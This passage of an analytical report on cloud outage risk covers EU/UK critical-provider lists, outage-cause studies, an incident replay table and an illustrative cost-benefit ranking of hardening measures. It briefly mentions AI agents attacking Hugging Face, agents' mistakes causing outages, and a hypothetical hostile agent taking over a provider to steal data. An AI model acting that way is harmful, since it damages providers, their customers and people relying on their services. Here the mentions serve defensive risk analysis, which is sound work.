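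International companies also worry about conflicting demands. When the UK designated Bloomberg, the company's European director said that "a coherent global approach will be key." EU and UK authorities agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). But the agreement doesn't make their rules the same, and it doesn't include the US, where most of the largest cloud companies are based.

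Both lists also have gaps. The EU published its list on the day of Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, and Cloudflare was not on it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) argued that some companies left off the list may meet the criteria, and that regulators could reach them by examining the designated companies' subcontractors. But that wouldn't cover a CDN that a bank hires directly. The EU authorities can add companies when they update the list each year. The nine companies on the UK's list don't include a specialist CDN, DNS or identity company either.

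Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also missing from both lists. British MPs asked in January 2026 for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Of these, the Treasury had designated only the cloud providers by early December. EU officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December that AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

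Regulators don't have to wait for those designations to ask AWS, Google or Microsoft how many customers a single account can affect before something stops it, and whether any agent has such an account. They could also ask the companies to have an agent's account make a harmful but valid change to a copy of the system, and to report how far the change spread.

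## Deciding what to harden first

Few organisations can afford all of these measures at once. One way to choose is to multiply the yearly chance of a failure by the damage a measure would avoid, then divide by the measure's cost. The damage can be estimated in units such as service-hours. The chance is harder to estimate, and studies of many past outages are the best place to start.

### How often each cause occurs

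In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) collected news articles and company reports on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. They could not find a cause for 355 of the outages. For the other 242 they recorded 340 causes, because some outages had several. Upgrades made up 16 percent of the causes, network failures and software bugs 15 percent each, wrong settings 10 percent, power failures 6 percent and security attacks 5 percent.

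*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016), a narrower study by Google engineers with better records, analysed 103 internal reports on failures in Google's networks over two years. Nearly 70 of the failures happened while someone was upgrading or reconfiguring the equipment concerned, though that work was not always the cause. Nearly 35 involved a software bug, and some involved both. Google wrote a report only the first time a particular failure happened, so these figures describe the variety of failures better than their frequency. The failures fell into 19 categories of cause, none of which accounted for more than 13 failures, so no single repair would have prevented most of them.

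Changes still seem to be the main cause of failures that spread widely. Liu, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *CAPA*, report that changes caused at least 58 percent of outages in Google's data-centre networks from 2018 onwards. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Uptime Archive*, found that configuration errors were the most common cause that Azure and Google Cloud gave for their outages in 2020, and the most common by a wide margin for outages that affected several regions. But 46 percent of the outages in the sample had no stated cause.

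The newest industry survey, *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), seems to contradict this. It reports that power problems caused 45 percent of data centres' most recent serious outages, based on 96 answers, but that question was about buildings. Of 403 respondents asked about the most common cause of any IT outage, 23 percent chose networks and 21 percent chose power. Among 59 respondents who had suffered a major outage at an outside provider, 54 percent named software or configuration errors as a common cause. This last group is small, but its answers are the most relevant to a customer of a large provider.

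The share of outages attributed to human error also depends on how a cause is defined. Gunawi and colleagues classified 4 percent of causes as human error. In the 2026 survey, 92 percent of 220 respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. Both can be true, because an outage classified as a bug may also involve a person who approved the change that exposed it.

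Attacks are a small share of outages, but some are very damaging. Donnellan and colleagues list ten of the worst public outages of 2025, and three were ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. One stopped online sales at the retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days. Another shut down Jaguar's factories for five weeks, at an estimated cost of £1.9 billion. The survey also leaves out most break-ins that don't interrupt a service, such as the theft of Microsoft's signing key.

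The chance of a major outage at one provider can be estimated from the summaries AWS publishes when an event has a broad impact, such as when a significant percentage of control-plane requests fail. There were ten such events from 2016 to 2025, six of them in Northern Virginia. That is about 0.6 a year in that region, not counting smaller outages, though not every event affected every customer.

### Replaying the incidents

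The next table shows how six kinds of measure would probably have affected 17 of the incidents described earlier. "Prevented" means the measure would probably have stopped the incident or kept it small, and a dash means little or no effect. Limits on wide changes include staged rollout and caps on deletions. Separate repair access includes a way into machines that won't start. The last two columns apply only to customers who had the substitute ready.

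| Incident | Limits on wide changes | Keys and administrator rights | Separate repair access | Narrower permissions | Second DNS | Second cloud or CDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn, 2016 | – | – | – | – | Prevented | – |
| Microsoft sign-in, March 2021 | Prevented | Prevented | – | – | – | – |
| Fastly, June 2021 | Prevented | – | – | – | – | Shortened |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Prevented | – | Shortened | – | – | – |
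| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | – | Prevented | – | – | – | – |
| Okta, 2023 | – | Prevented | – | Prevented | – | – |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Prevented | – | Shortened | – | – | – |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Prevented | – | – | – | – | Shortened |
| AWS, October 2025 | Shortened | – | Shortened | – | – | Shortened |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | Shortened |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Prevented | – | Shortened | – | – | Shortened |
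| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Prevented | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Prevented | – | – | Prevented | – | Shortened |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | – | – | – | Prevented | – | Shortened |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | – | Prevented | – | Prevented | – | – |
| Google Cloud London, October 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Shortened |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

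Limits on wide changes would have prevented eight of the incidents, twice as many as any other measure, but none of the three break-ins at Microsoft, Okta and Hugging Face. Better protection of keys and administrator rights would probably have stopped the break-ins, although hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face and might have found another way in.

A second cloud or CDN would have shortened eight incidents, but only for customers who could switch quickly. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage lasted 25 minutes, less than the 41 minutes that switching took in the earlier example. Lopez and Nkameni treat a backup plan as equivalent to having none if it takes effect only after the outage has ended.

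None of the six measures would have done much about the Microsoft 365 outage. The defects that caused it and the Azure Front Door outage both got past a staged rollout, so the dashes for these two outages in the first column mean that more staging would not have helped.

A replay like this can easily make a measure look better than it is, because anyone who knows how a failure happened can think of a rule that would have stopped it. The best check is to look at a measure that a company has used for years. Liu and colleagues describe a Google system called CAPA, which sits between engineers' tools and the data-centre networks. It limits how many changes can happen at once, monitors the network's health and stops a change if it would leave too little working capacity.

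They reviewed every serious outage from 2018 to 2022 that a change had triggered. In 84 percent of them, at least one of the system's protections had helped or would have helped. Limiting the rate of changes, combined with monitoring and automatic stopping, applied to 74 percent. Protecting spare capacity applied to 47 percent, and keeping failures inside one part of the network applied to 11 percent. In the table above, 12 incidents began with a change or deletion, and limits would have prevented or shortened nine of them (75 percent). The close match with the 74 percent figure is partly luck, since the table contains only famous cases.

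Google found that, relative to the size of its network, the number of serious incidents triggered by changes fell by 73 percent between 2018 and 2022, and their total duration fell by 82 percent. Google could not run a controlled experiment on its customers, so other improvements may explain part of the decline. But the system clearly helped when a bug changed the intended settings for every data-centre network at once and automated tools began a huge number of updates. It let only a few through and raised an alarm about the backlog.

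### An illustrative ranking

Suppose 160 services depend on one provider, and each loses $20,000 for every hour it is down. An outage then costs $3.2 million an hour, or $16 million for a typical major outage of five hours. The yearly chance of a major outage is 60 percent, the rate in Northern Virginia. If changes cause 58 percent of major outages, as in Google's networks, the yearly chance of one caused by a change is about 35 percent. The costs and the remaining chances are invented to show the method.

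For mistakes, the savings are as follows:

- Limits on wide changes avoid three quarters of the damage from a bad change.
- Narrower permissions avoid half the damage from an agent's mistake, which has a 15 percent chance of causing a major outage each year.
- Separate repair access saves half an hour on average.
- A second DNS provider avoids the whole of a DNS outage, which has a 5 percent chance, and costs each customer $10,000 a year.
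- Protecting keys avoids half the damage from deleting one too early, also a 5 percent chance.
- A second cloud saves four of the five hours and costs each customer $1 million a year.

Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that a hostile agent takes over the provider and does $400 million of damage, mostly by stealing data. Protecting keys and administrator rights would avoid half of that damage. Limits on changes would avoid much less, because an intruder can steal data without changing anything. A second DNS provider would help only if the agent stopped DNS. Suppose that is equally likely and would cost $16 million.

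The score is the damage avoided for each dollar spent, so a measure pays for itself if it scores more than 1.

| Measure | Cost a year | Mistakes: chance × damage avoided | Score for mistakes | Hostile agents: damage avoided | Score for hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on wide changes | $2m | 35% × $12m | 2.10 | $60m | 0.15 |
| Narrower agent permissions | $1m | 15% × $8m | 1.20 | $100m | 0.50 |
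| Separate repair access | $1m | 60% × $1.6m | 0.96 | $20m | 0.10 |
| Second DNS provider | $1.6m | 5% × $16m | 0.50 | $16m | 0.05 |
| Keys and administrator rights | $1m | 5% × $8m | 0.40 | $200m | 1.00 |
| Second cloud | $160m | 60% × $12.8m | 0.05 | $80m | 0.003 |

The two rankings differ most on keys and administrator rights, which rank fifth for mistakes and first for hostile agents. A provider pays for each measure only once, so it can add the two scores. The next table shows the combined scores and then the results of changing one assumption at a time.

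| Measure | Original assumptions | Hostile agents ten times as likely | Outages last twice as long | Second providers share half their failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on wide changes | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Narrower agent permissions | 1.7 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Keys and administrator rights | 1.4 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Separate repair access | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Second DNS provider | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
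| Second cloud | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The bottom two places in the ranking never change. Limits on wide changes stay in the top three, but keys and administrator rights range from first to fourth. They overtake limits once the yearly chance of a hostile takeover exceeds about 1 percent. Nobody knows whether the real chance exceeds that, since no agent is publicly known to have taken over a major provider. If outages last twice as long and separate repair access saves twice as much time, repair access overtakes keys and administrator rights.

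The score for narrower permissions is the least certain, because there is no good estimate of how often agents cause major outages. If the chance of such an outage is 3 percent a year instead of 15, the score falls to 0.7 and the measure drops to fourth place. If the chance is 30 percent, the score rises to 2.9 and the measure ranks first.

The scores also change after the provider builds each measure. Suppose it starts with limits on wide changes, and they catch three quarters of agents' mistakes and early key deletions. Protecting keys and administrator rights now scores 1.1, narrower permissions 0.8 and separate repair access about 0.6. Protecting keys and administrator rights was third on the original list, but it should now be built second. A provider should therefore recalculate after each measure instead of following the original order.

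Given these numbers, a provider equally worried about mistakes and intruders could reasonably start with limits and then protect keys. One that holds very sensitive data could reverse the order. If different teams do the work, both can happen at the same time.

An individual customer may need to harden things in a completely different order. At the $1.85 million an hour that Haranas cites for a high-impact outage, a second cloud would score 4.4 for mistakes and a second DNS provider 46. Shared failures matter much more for such a customer than they appear to in the table. If half of all failures hit both clouds, the second cloud's score falls to 2.2. The customer has to choose among substitutes, its own agents' permissions and its own emergency accounts.

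### The case for reducing concentration first

Even with all of these measures, 160 services would still depend on one company. A critic could argue that regulators should start by splitting those services among several providers, because that limits the damage from every cause, including causes nobody has thought of. The Microsoft 365 outage is good evidence for this view, since none of the six measures would have made much difference to it. Spreading customers out would also make each provider a less valuable target.

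The ranking misses this benefit because it uses averages. Suppose four providers serve 40 services each, and each has the same 0.5 percent chance of a hostile takeover. The expected damage is still $2 million a year, so the split scores zero. But the worst single takeover costs $100 million instead of $400 million. If harm grows with the square of the damage, the split would be worthwhile even if each small provider were up to four times as likely to be taken over as the large one.

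This is a strong argument for a regulator who mainly fears a day when nobody can pay for food, but it doesn't justify delaying the other measures. Moving 160 services or breaking up a company could take many years, while Cloudflare slowed the release of most of its settings within months. The smaller providers would also still need limits on changes and protection for their keys.

The four might also share software, staff or an AI model. If an intruder's agent got into one, it could try the same method on the others with little extra effort. Spare equipment doesn't guarantee independence either. Gunawi and colleagues found many outages at services that already had backups. In some cases the system didn't detect the failure, and in others the switch to the backup failed or the same bug stopped both the main system and its backup.

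A single company can get some of the same benefit by splitting its customers into separate groups. If the 160 services are in four equal groups, each with its own signing key, a stolen key reaches only 40 of them. This is probably the best place to start because it needs no new companies and customers don't have to move. Splitting customers doesn't help if a system that all the groups share fails, or if the company goes out of business. A regulator worried about those cases should begin the slower work of adding providers at the same time.

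### Signs that a ranking is wrong

A ranking is suspect if it includes the benefit of an untested recovery plan. Liu and colleagues warn that engineers rarely use Google's emergency tools, so bugs are more likely to appear when the tools are needed. Google regularly tests the tools on a small scale and builds them partly from the same code as its everyday tools. In the example above, if separate repair access works only half the time, its score falls from 1.1 to about 0.5 and it no longer pays for itself.

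A ranking based only on visible outages will put too little weight on break-ins and may miss many failures. Talluri and colleagues found little overlap between the failures reported by companies and those reported by users, although major failures often appeared in both. A provider should also count near misses, failed attacks and periods when its logs were missing.

One extreme event can also determine the whole order. A single outage in 2019 made up 73 percent of the total duration of serious incidents in Google's networks that were caused by changes over five years. The provider should repeat the calculation without the worst event. If the order changes, it should treat the affected measures as roughly tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as which it can finish sooner.

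A source that contributes too many cases can also skew the results. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems, but 429 of them come from the software company Atlassian and only 120 from Azure. An overall breakdown of causes would therefore reflect Atlassian's products, and its willingness to publish reports, more than cloud companies in general.

A ranking may also leave out other companies' failures. In the 2026 survey, 83 percent of 310 respondents said their risk assessments covered data-centre operations, but only 39 percent said they covered systemic risk from outside suppliers. An organisation in the other 61 percent could spend its whole budget on better generators, and its staff would still be unable to sign in if its identity provider failed.
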